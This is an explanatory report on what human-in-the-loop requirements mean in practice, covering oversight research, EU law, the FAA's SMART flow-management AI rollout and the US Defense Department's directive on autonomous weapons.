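# Human-in-the-loop requirements in air traffic control, defence and patent law

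## What it means to keep a human in the loop

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule or official commitment that keeps a person involved in a decision that a machine could otherwise make alone. Public agencies that adopt artificial intelligence (AI) often express it as a promise that humans will remain in charge, which refers to different acts in air traffic control, defence and patent law. An air traffic controller separates aircraft, keeping them at least a minimum distance apart. A military commander or operator authorises the use of force. Patent law has two human roles to protect, the inventor who conceives the invention and the patent office examiner who decides whether it deserves a patent.

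Human decisions in these fields differ in how much time they allow and whether mistakes can be corrected. A controller may have a minute or less to notice that two aircraft are converging, and a collision, like a missile strike, cannot be reversed. A patent examiner can spend hours on an application, and a court can cancel the patent years later if the examiner was wrong to grant it.

The usual terms classify systems by what they can do without a person. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until someone decides or approves. For example, an air-defence battery may track an incoming missile but wait for the operator's command to fire. If the battery instead fires by itself while the operator watches and can stop it, the human is on the loop. Decision-support systems recommend or rank options but leave the formal decision to a person, such as a search tool that ranks earlier patents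 for an examiner to read.

These terms describe only formal power, so an operator who approves every recommendation within a second is still, by definition, in the loop. Oversight is nominal when a person has the formal power to decide but in practice does not catch or correct the system's errors. It is effective when the person has the authority, information, time and skill to catch errors, and does catch them at a measured rate.

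### Keeping the decision and losing the information

In the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the human factors design standard of the US Federal Aviation Administration, automation means that a device independently accomplishes a function which a human formerly carried out. One job contains several such functions, and an agency can automate some of them and leave the rest. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out a framework for choosing which ones, and how far to go. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish four functions, which in air traffic control look roughly like this:

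- gathering information (radar and transponders report where each aircraft is);
- analysing it (software projects the tracks forward and flags a pair that will come too close);
- deciding (someone or something chooses which aircraft should turn or climb);
- acting (the instruction goes out to the pilot).

Each of the four functions can run anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. A promise that a human decides therefore sets the level of automation for only one of them, and everything the human knows about the case could still come from an automated system.

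The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 shows how much can go wrong in that gap. Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones* how maintenance workers accidentally cut off the plant's feedwater and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that the system held too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that the automation had started. The core went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of it melted.

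These operators had the authority to override the automatic safety system, and they made the accident worse by doing so because their instruments misled them. It would have been true all night to say that a human makes the final decision. A commander who chooses among targets that software has nominated, or an examiner who reads only the documents that a search tool has ranked highest, depends on the machine's earlier steps just as the operators depended on their instruments.

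### What an overseer needs

A human overseer needs the authority to stop, change or refuse what the system does, and the refusal must take effect. The overseer must also know enough about the situation and the system to recognise an error, and have time to use that knowledge before the outcome is fixed. Finally, the overseer needs the skill to judge the case and, where necessary, to do the work without the machine.

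*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out conditions closely related to these four. It draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, and takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. It defines an overseer as effective if and only if she has causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of her decision situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Causal power is close to authority, and epistemic access is close to information. Causal power excludes what the paper calls pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's interventions by default.

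Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure, training and expertise as influences on their conditions, not as conditions themselves. Someone with a few seconds to respond to a warning, for example, may not learn enough to respond well and, in the extreme case, may not manage to press the button at all. It is practical to make time and skill separate conditions, because the three sectors differ most in the time a person has to respond, and an outsider can check time with a clock and skill in a simulator or an examination.

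Sterz and colleagues count the ability to keep paying attention as part of self-control. Their example is an overseer of autonomous vehicles whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. They also require fitting intentions, which rules out an overseer with a conflict of interest. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies both points to job design and argues for stimulating tasks and real autonomy, because a well-designed job makes attention and good intentions more likely. A person could have authority, information, time and skill and still not look, so the definition of effective oversight needs its last clause, the measured rate of errors caught. Sterz and colleagues regard effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say what rate is enough in a given setting.

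### Bainbridge's ironies

Doubts about human monitors are much older than machine learning. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating a process can add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. The argument rests on five premises.

1. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator whatever remains. Usually that means watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
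2. Skill decays without use. An experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now be an inexperienced one, and she will have to take over at the moment when something unusual has happened and the task demands more skill than normal.
3. A working picture of the process takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the plant. Someone who must act quickly has to act on minimal information.
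4. People cannot watch for rare events. Vigilance studies going back to 1950 had found that even highly motivated people lose effective visual attention after about half an hour if very little happens.
5. The computer is there because it does the job better than the operator. If it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, then the person cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task."

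The better the automation works, the worse prepared its human backup will be. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training. She also worried that later generations of monitors would lack the skills that those of her day had learned by doing the work by hand.

Bainbridge's proposals kept the human operator. She recommended a period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. She also recommended alarms so that operators would not have to stare at a display, and automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

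Her examples came mainly from chemical and power plants, with some from the flight deck, and some of her premises carry over better than others. The point about vigilance fits a person watching a screen for a rare conflict far better than it fits a patent examiner, who works actively on one application after another. The points about decaying skill and checking a superior machine could apply equally to both.

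### Elish's moral crumple zone

Bainbridge was concerned with whether the operator can do the job, and Elish with who takes the blame when the operator cannot. Elish named the "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In her version, the human absorbs the blame, leaving the technology's reputation intact.

Elish starts from the claim that control in an automated system is spread among designers, managers, regulators, software and operators, but responsibility has not been spread in the same way. For decades, US aviation rules have made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it, although autopilots now do most of the flying, and courts have upheld that position. Certification adds to the imbalance because an autopilot counts as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over.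 If the handover itself fails, certification does not cover the failure, and only the pilot is left to blame. Elish infers that the nearest operator will tend to attract blame for outcomes over which they had limited control. After the Three Mile Island accident, early headlines blamed human error, and the articles mentioned the control room's poor design further down.

Elish picked her cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often it happens, and she wrote about public perceptions of blame in the United States, not legal liability. She also offers a counterexample in the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses because of a software fault. The blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and the press reported it only after months of inquiry.

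Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so an overseer who lacks any of them is both ineffective and the wrong person to blame. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. An agency that puts a person in the loop without the means to change the outcome may end up with an overseer who does not feel responsible but whom the public holds responsible anyway.

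### Green's survey of 41 policies

Governments still kept writing human oversight into law. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 documents that require or recommend it for public-sector algorithms: 23 enacted or proposed laws, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about controversial risk-scoring tools in US criminal justice and child welfare. Green sorts them by the principle each one emphasises.

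| Requirement | Documents | Typical wording or example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | EU data protection law and its many imitators |
| Preserve human discretion | 14 | Judges may depart from a risk score |
| Demand "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

The documents that call for meaningful input come closest to setting a test. Together, they suggest that the reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without relying on the algorithm's advice. Green found that none of them defines "meaningful" precisely.

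His first criticism is that most research finds people unable to do what these policies ask of them. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available information shows it to be wrong. An agency can also escape restrictions on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who rubber-stamps the output.

The second criticism is political. If oversight does not work, a rule that permits an algorithm on condition of oversight makes a tool look legitimate when the agency perhaps should not use it at all, and shifts accountability from the leaders who bought it to the staff who operate it. Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score when sentencing. The court relied on judicial discretion as the safeguard, and upheld the sentence because the trial judge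 would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that the score serves no purpose if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and that letting it do so brings back all the concerns that led the court to insist on discretion.

He proposes to reverse the burden of proof, so that human oversight is presumed ineffective unless evidence supports it. Before using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision, an agency would have to publish a report explaining why the algorithm suits the decision and what evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The evidence would come from experiments, first with laypeople and then with the practitioners who will use the system. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could adopt the algorithm, and the agency would continue to monitor overrides afterwards.

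### The case for human review

The best reply to Green, made by Sterz and colleagues, is that his evidence counts against badly equipped reviewers and not human review as such. They describe the research as mixed, point to studies in which operators did identify a system's errors, and argue that both critics and advocates have lacked a clear account of when to expect oversight to work. A reviewer without causal power or adequate knowledge will fail, but that failure is little evidence of how a reviewer with both would perform. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge's theme, goes further and treats the variability of human performance as an asset without which procedures and automation would seldom work.

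Another objection to Green's remedy is that it adds procedure. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, warns that new procedural burdens, however well meant, can weaken a government that is already risk-averse, and that well-resourced interests exploit such procedures more readily than everyone else. He would adapt ordinary administrative law to the new tools. This is an argument against Green's approval process, but it gives no reason to think that human review works.

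The two positions are closer than they seem. Sterz and colleagues want conditions that somebody can verify, and Green accepts that design and training might improve oversight somewhat. They disagree about what to assume while evidence is missing. Green draws largely on courts, police forces and welfare offices, where reviewers often get little feedback on whether an override was right, whereas an air traffic controller who misjudges a conflict finds out very quickly. His scepticism is a reasonable starting point for the three sectors here, but his evidence does little to establish that it is correct for them.

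### Legal tests of meaningful involvement

European law has gone furthest in making human involvement something a court can examine. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, but under the first two the person can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome. To prevent organisations from avoiding the rule through nominal human review, European data protection regulators, whose guidance Green quotes, insist that oversight be more than "a token gesture" and that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision.

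The Court of Justice of the European Union tightened the test in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the person would be left unprotected, because the agency would not count as making a decision and the bank could not explain the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal.

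In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, the judgment extends the legal test to the analysing function as well as the deciding function. It also makes actual behaviour relevant, because the test depends on how heavily the human relies on the output. The Court did not quantify "strongly." Article 22 has little relevance to the three sectors. It protects individuals against decisions about them that use their personal data. An instruction to turn an aircraft is not such a decision, and military operations lie largely outside EU law.

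The EU's AI Act instead regulates the design of the system. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk AI to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

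Of the four conditions, Article 14 covers authority and information fairly well. Article 26 addresses skill by requiring the organisation using the system to assign overseers with the necessary competence and training. Article 14 does not mention time or any rate of errors caught. Sterz and colleagues call its list a loose collection of items at different levels of abstraction, with a concrete stop button next to a vague duty to enable understanding. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how authorities might check compliance, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. Authorities using a checklist could certify nominal oversight without anyone noticing.

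None of this binds anyone yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation delayed the high-risk rules. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Systems already in service by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

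### How far the AI Act reaches the three sectors

Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. If equipment also has a civilian use, the exclusion does not cover that use.

Civil aviation is mostly outside Article 14 too. The Act's list of critical infrastructure in Annex III includes road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not air traffic. Annex I does list EU aviation law, but in a section whose products are exempt from most of the Act, and the entries there concern aviation security and unmanned aircraft. Since 27 July 2026, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108* has required EU rule-makers to take the Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into account when they write aviation rules on AI safety components. The EU's aviation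 safety agency, EASA, has responded with proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it hopes to extend to further areas of aviation. A European air traffic controller's role will therefore depend on what those aviation rules require.

The 2024 text of Annex III covers eight areas, none of which includes patent examination. The nearest entry concerns AI that helps judicial authorities interpret facts and law, but patent examiners work for administrative offices. A patent office could still come under the Act for other uses of AI, such as screening job applicants.

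For US agencies, the EU AI Act is mainly a point of comparison, because it applies to organisations outside the EU only if they place systems on the EU market or the output of their systems is used there. The FAA, the Department of Defense and the US Patent and Trademark Office each work under their own rules, and the wording of those rules determines what their promises to keep a human in the loop require.

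## What air traffic controllers still decide

The FAA's promise that humans will stay in charge of air traffic refers mainly to separation, which means keeping aircraft a safe distance apart. The agency's new AI system helps with flow management, the planning of routes and departure times so that demand does not exceed the capacity of airports and airspace. Controllers keep their authority over separation, but the system influences how many aircraft reach them and when.

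### Flow management and separation

Controllers divide the airspace at cruising altitude into sectors, each managed by one controller or a small team. Using radar, they normally keep aircraft there at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. When two flight paths converge, the controller chooses which aircraft to move, tells its pilot to turn, climb, descend or change speed, and listens as the pilot repeats the instruction. This may take less than a minute, and nobody else approves the instruction first.

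A controller can keep track of only so many aircraft at once, so flow managers try to keep each sector and airport below its limit. In the United States, they work at the Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, with traffic managers at individual facilities. If thunderstorms are likely to halve an airport's arrivals in the afternoon, flow managers can hold flights at their departure airports or route them around the weather. They usually make these decisions hours ahead. A poor decision typically causes delays and wastes fuel, and managers can often correct it before the aircraft leaves the gate.

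Controllers have therefore always separated traffic that somebody else arranged. What is new is that AI now helps to arrange it.

### How a recommendation travels

The system is called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). The FAA's contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), describes it as an enhancement within Flow Management Data and Services, a larger platform that is to become the Command Center's main system. Until now, staff have often had to piece together weather and airport capacity information from many screens and spreadsheets. A recommendation passes through five steps.

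1. SMART collects about 200 streams of data, which include weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing, according to General Aviation News' *FAA Launches New AI Air Traffic Control Tool* (2026).
2. Its software predicts where aircraft will be, how much traffic the system can handle, and where congestion or weather will cause trouble. An industry official quoted by Daleo, in *FAA Developing ATC Tech to Predict the Future*, said the FAA wanted forecasts from six months to a few hours before a flight.
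3. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and forward scheduling recommendations to the Command Center, as Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*.
4. The Command Center sends the recommendations to individual air traffic facilities.
5. Local managers at each facility decide whether to implement them, and controllers separate the traffic that results.

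By the usual definitions, this is decision support with a human in the loop, because nothing happens to a flight until people act on the advice. The role of the specialists in the third step is less clear. FAA officials told General Aviation News that specialists use the platform to see future conditions and "make recommendations to fix the problems before they arise." But the FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes software that continuously updates its own planning recommendations. Specialists who work out the solution themselves are planning with better information, whereas those who receive a finished solution and pass it on are reviewers, and could end up approving solutions without checking them.

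Reports also differ on who may refuse the AI tool's recommendations. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) quotes a New York Times description of advice that controllers can "heed or ignore." *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool* (Belmore, 2026) gives the FAA's position that staff review every recommendation and a facility's local leadership can accept or decline it. The difference matters because controllers have to handle the traffic after a manager accepts a recommendation.

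Airlines also have a stake in refusal because the flights are theirs. Days before the launch of the FAA's new tool, they still could not find out whether they could opt out, according to a Politico report cited in Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool* (2026).

### From contract to nationwide use

The FAA announced on 22 June 2026 that it had chosen Air Space Intelligence, a software company, to build both SMART and the platform around it under a 12-year, $875 million contract. Alaska Airlines dispatchers have used the company's Flyways software to help plan routes since 2021. Rose (2026), in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, describes how Flyways combines traffic, wind and weather data, predicts how a flight will unfold and suggests more efficient routes, from which the dispatcher chooses. Alaska says Flyways saves roughly a million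 gallons of fuel a year.

Dispatchers were sceptical at first, but an Alaska manager told Rose that they changed their minds once they saw the results, which were almost immediate. That is only partly encouraging for SMART. An airline dispatcher plans the airline's own flights and soon learns whether a route worked, but an FAA manager who accepts a schedule change affects many airlines and several facilities at once, and may never learn what would have happened without it.

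Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised "a slow roll into the airspace" in mid-September (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). On 21 September the FAA began using SMART in a limited mode around Washington, covering Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. *Feds Begin Leaving The Skies To AI In DC* (Chemello, 2026) gave 2028 as the expected date for full use at airports across the country. But on 10 November the FAA announced it was extending the system to all 22 centres that control en route traffic.

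Lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national deployment, but the expansion came on day 50. By then, the FAA said, SMART had helped find new routes for 180 flights, cutting an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel from each. That is three or four flights a day and about 30 hours in total, a small sample for judging a national system. The figures also cover only successes, and nobody outside the agency can calculate an override rate without knowing how many recommendations specialists or local managers rejected. Minutes saved also do not measure whether reviewers catch bad advice.

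Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure led to a nationwide ground stop, an order that keeps departing aircraft on the ground. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The lack of a direct connection protects against one kind of failure, but not against a poor forecast that people accept and pass on.

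### What the FAA's assurance leaves open

The FAA promises in its fact sheet that "air traffic controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated," with help from SMART. Duffy made a broader promise in CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*, saying that "we do not replace humans in how we manage the airspace," which would also cover flow management.

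The narrower promise appears to be true. SMART does not issue instructions to pilots, and none of its critics has given an example of the software separating aircraft. But a controller's job gets harder as a sector fills up, and SMART is meant to influence how full each sector will be.

Suppose the software underestimates a storm and recommends sending extra flights through a sector in the early afternoon. The specialists see nothing wrong, and the facility's manager accepts the recommendation. By two o'clock pilots are asking to fly around the clouds, and the controller has more aircraft than usual and less room for them. The controller can put aircraft into holding patterns or refuse to take more from the neighbouring sector, and a supervisor can ask for restrictions upstream, but all of this takes effort when the controller is already busy. The controller has to handle the traffic caused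 by the software's mistake without ever having had a recommendation to reject.

Human planners make the same mistake now, with worse data. If SMART's forecasts are better than theirs, sectors will overload less often and controllers will have more time for each decision. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford makes this argument when he says the software will ease controllers' workload. The argument is good, but it depends on how accurate the forecasts are, particularly in bad weather, and on how the FAA uses the capacity it gains. The FAA fact sheet lists room for new airlines, cargo operators and "advanced air mobility" aircraft, such as air taxis, among the benefits, and any capacity used for that traffic will not reduce controllers' workload.

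### The union, Congress and the agency's replies

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the controllers' union, supports the modernisation programme. Its president, Nick Daniels, has said that SMART plans ahead of the day's traffic and that humans would still separate aircraft. He said in an April story carried by Michigan Public (2026) that controllers can give more of their effort to "the critical" as technology takes over more of the routine work.

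Bainbridge's argument is a reason for caution here, because operators do routine work to maintain the skill and the picture of the traffic that they need for critical work. SMART avoids most of this problem for now because it takes over parts of the planning, while controllers still practise separation on every shift. Her warning applies more directly to the planners, and would apply to controllers if a later system took over routine separation.

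Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, objected on the day of the launch. He co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus. According to Belmore, Beyer said he had learned that the FAA had not consulted controllers on SMART's design or trained them on it before local airports adopted it. He wanted the agency to suspend SMART at least until controllers' feedback and independently verified stress tests had shown it was safe. Many residents of his district were still uneasy after the January 2025 collision near the airport between an airliner and a military helicopter, which killed 67 people.

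The agency replied that SMART cannot replace controllers or take control of an aircraft. The chief executives of United, Delta, American and Southwest praised the system in the FAA's announcement, despite reports that airlines were privately alarmed. Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that Beyer later had what he called "a good conversation" with Bedford, which eased some of his worries. But a week later, he and five other House members led the call for a pause announced in Representative Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, McClain Delaney, Beyer, Mfume, Subramanyam, and Elfreth Lead Calls to Pause* (2026).

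Their letter of 9 October, published by Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026), asked for a signed safety risk assessment and for test results in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages. It also asked whether the FAA had waived or shortened any safety review to meet the launch date, and it asked about M-25-21, a White House budget office memorandum that classes AI in "traffic control systems" as high-impact. Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment, obtain an independent review of its likely effects and train its operators. An agency that regards SMART as a planning aid could argue that it is not a traffic control system. The distinction between planning and separation would then reduce the checks that the law requires, as well as reassure the public.

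Ryan notes that the FAA's announcement of the national expansion did not address the questions about testing and training. Twenty-four House Democrats, led by Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, wrote again on 24 November to say they had yet to receive "any substantive information" showing that the FAA had properly validated SMART before expanding it. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace, and asked for a response by 30 November. Larsen and colleagues had requested an audit in October.

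These objections concern missing evidence and do not show that SMART is unsafe. The FAA has mostly responded to a different worry, that a machine will take the controller's job. If the reports of retaliation are accurate, they would also matter for oversight, because the staff who use a system are often the first to notice its mistakes.

### Why staffing matters

The FAA had approximately 11,000 fully certified controllers in April 2026, about 12 per cent below its target of 12,563, according to the workforce plan it released in May (FAA, 2026). Another 4,000 people were in training, including about 1,000 who had been fully certified elsewhere and were learning a new facility. A new recruit can take more than two years to certify, so hiring cannot close the gap quickly. The agency plans to recruit 2,200 controllers in fiscal year 2026, 2,300 in 2027 and 2,400 in 2028.

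The promise that controllers will stay in charge can be kept only if enough of them are on duty and rested. The FAA links excessive overtime to fatigue and burnout. In the October letter, the lawmakers said automation bias was a particular risk for overworked staff. That concern applies first to the specialists and managers who read SMART's output, since controllers may never see its recommendations directly. For controllers, the bigger risk is having more aircraft than they have time to handle.

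Staffing is also one of SMART's inputs. When a facility is short of people, the software can treat this as reduced capacity, as it would bad weather, and suggest moving flights elsewhere or delaying them. This protects the controllers on duty, but it could also make a chronic shortage easier to tolerate and so weaken the pressure to fix it. Beyer makes a similar complaint, that the government should not use AI "as a substitute for rebuilding" the workforce. The FAA's plan raises hiring and also relies on AI planning tools to simplify the airspace that controllers manage.

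### EASA's levels of AI

In 2024 the European regulator EASA published guidance that makes finer distinctions between these arrangements. It sorts AI by the role left to the human user and builds on the same four functions as Parasuraman and colleagues' model.

| EASA level | What the system does | The user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
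| 1B, cognitive assistance | Helps to choose a decision or action | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out tasks under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Works with the user towards a shared goal and can act under supervision | Partial |
| 3A, advanced automation | Decides and acts, but a human can override it | Limited |
| 3B, advanced automation | Decides and acts, and no human can override it | None |

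A 2A system cooperates by keeping to tasks assigned in advance, while a 2B system can collaborate by sharing its assessment of the situation and helping to change the plan as events unfold. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, which cover human factors as well as the quality of data and software.

EASA's rules do not bind the FAA, and the classifications here are an interpretation of the definitions, not a ruling by either agency. SMART fits level 1B if it proposes schedule changes, and 1A if it only forecasts congestion and specialists decide how to relieve it. Based on the fact sheet, 1B is more likely.

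For comparison, the British air traffic provider NATS has been testing a tool called Aimee at Heathrow. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* explains that human controllers have to look back and forth between aircraft, while Aimee has a 360-degree view. A tool that watches the airfield and supplies information belongs at level 1A on the EASA scale, though the scale has no legal force at Heathrow either, because the UK has left EASA. Higher levels are so far mostly confined to research such as Project Bluebird, a British programme that tests AI agents as controllers in simulated airspace.

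Aimee is at or below SMART's level on this scale, but it works much closer to the moment of danger. If it misses an aircraft and the controller has come to rely on it, the controller may have seconds to recover, whereas a bad SMART forecast may leave hours. EASA's levels measure how much authority the human keeps, but they give little indication of how much time the human has to use it, and none of whether anyone does. For example, a manager who accepts every recommendation without reading it still has full authority under level 1B.

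### The assurance against the four conditions

Controllers clearly have authority over separation. The facility's managers have authority over SMART's advice, and one question in the October letter was whether controllers can override a recommendation after those managers have accepted it. If they cannot, controllers bear the consequences of a bad plan but can only manage the traffic it produces. Elish's moral crumple zone is a risk here, because an investigator would find the controller's recorded instructions long before finding a forecast from that morning.

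Information is the weakest of the four. Local managers know their own staff, equipment and weather, and can reject advice that conflicts with that knowledge, but they are poorly placed to check the national forecast behind the advice. Bedford told an industry conference in May that none of the FAA's facilities could see the entire national airspace in a unified way. SMART supplies that view, but a facility has no equivalent of its own to compare it with. Phillip Buckendorf, the contractor's chief executive, has said that users who spent 10 or 20 years deciding from static displays now decide from "a predictive picture." Those users need to know how often the picture is wrong, and in what conditions.

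Time favours the planners, who may have hours to question a recommendation. For controllers, it depends on how many aircraft the plan sends them.

Controllers use their skills daily, and no evidence so far suggests that SMART has weakened them. Training on the new system is more of a concern, because lawmakers had heard from several sources that frontline safety workers learned of the launch only days in advance or not at all. Over time, flow managers could lose the ability to plan without SMART, and they would need that ability in an outage. The House Democrats asked about safeguards for this case, three years after a flight-plan processing failure in the UK forced staff there to work by hand.

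An outsider could check much of this from records if the FAA logged, for each recommendation, what SMART advised, who reviewed it, whether the facility accepted it, and how the predicted traffic compared with what controllers received. The October letter asked whether the National Traffic Management Log or a similar system already holds the acceptances and overrides. If it does, the FAA could now publish an override rate and the number of times an accepted recommendation left a sector with more traffic than forecast.

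## Human judgment over the use of force

In air traffic control, a controller issues every instruction that separates two aircraft. The US Department of Defense sets a looser standard for weapons, requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A weapon can meet that standard even if nobody approves individual strikes.

The promise comes from Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in 2012 (DefenseScoop, 2026). *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023) replaced it in January 2023, but the core stayed the same, according to the official news article *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The directive is internal policy, not a statute, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. President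 Trump ordered a revision in June 2026.

### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator." The 2012 version, quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists, had "a human operator," but dropping "human" did not change the meaning because the current glossary defines an operator as a person.

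Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning a person can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

| Category | Who selects the target | Can the operator stop it after activation? | Human's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Depends on the weapon | In the loop when selecting |
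| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Yes | On the loop |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Not necessarily | Possibly neither |

A "fire and forget" missile is semi-autonomous. The pilot chooses an enemy aircraft and launches the missile, which then guides itself to the target. The pilot may have no way to recall it.

The boundary between the categories depends on how precisely the operator has to choose targets. An operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leave the weapon to attack the vehicles in it. A model of tank is too general to count as a group, so an operator who sends a weapon to destroy any T-72 it finds has not selected a target under the directive, and the weapon is autonomous.

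A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and decide when to fire, as long as the operator controls the choice of target. Of Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions, the human needs to keep only the decision. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) finds that people regularly conflate these categories and argues for updating the definitions without replacing them.

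Several things fall outside the directive altogether, including cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and munitions that an operator guides by hand.

### What "appropriate" requires

The directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment." The US government explained the phrase in a 2018 paper for a United Nations expert group. It argued that no single level of judgment suits every situation, and that the right level can vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. It said that human judgment over the use of force meant human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and did not necessarily require manual control.

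The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop for every engagement. It sets out how the department may develop and field weapons that select their own targets, which would make no sense if a person had to approve each target. It also does not require a human on the loop for every autonomous weapon, because only some of them are designed for operator supervision.

Its more concrete duties concern what happens before anyone fires:

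- A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts to it.
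- The military departments must certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgment, and must have lawyers review the weapon.

These duties cover authority, information and skill reasonably well, but not time, the fourth condition for effective oversight. The directive limits how long a weapon may take to complete an engagement, but it sets no minimum time for a person to consider a target and no rate at which operators must catch errors. Its glossary defines reducing failure as bringing unintended engagements down to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. This definition is sensible because no weapon could meet a standard of zero risk, but the directive leaves the acceptable level to other officials and does not require them to publish it.

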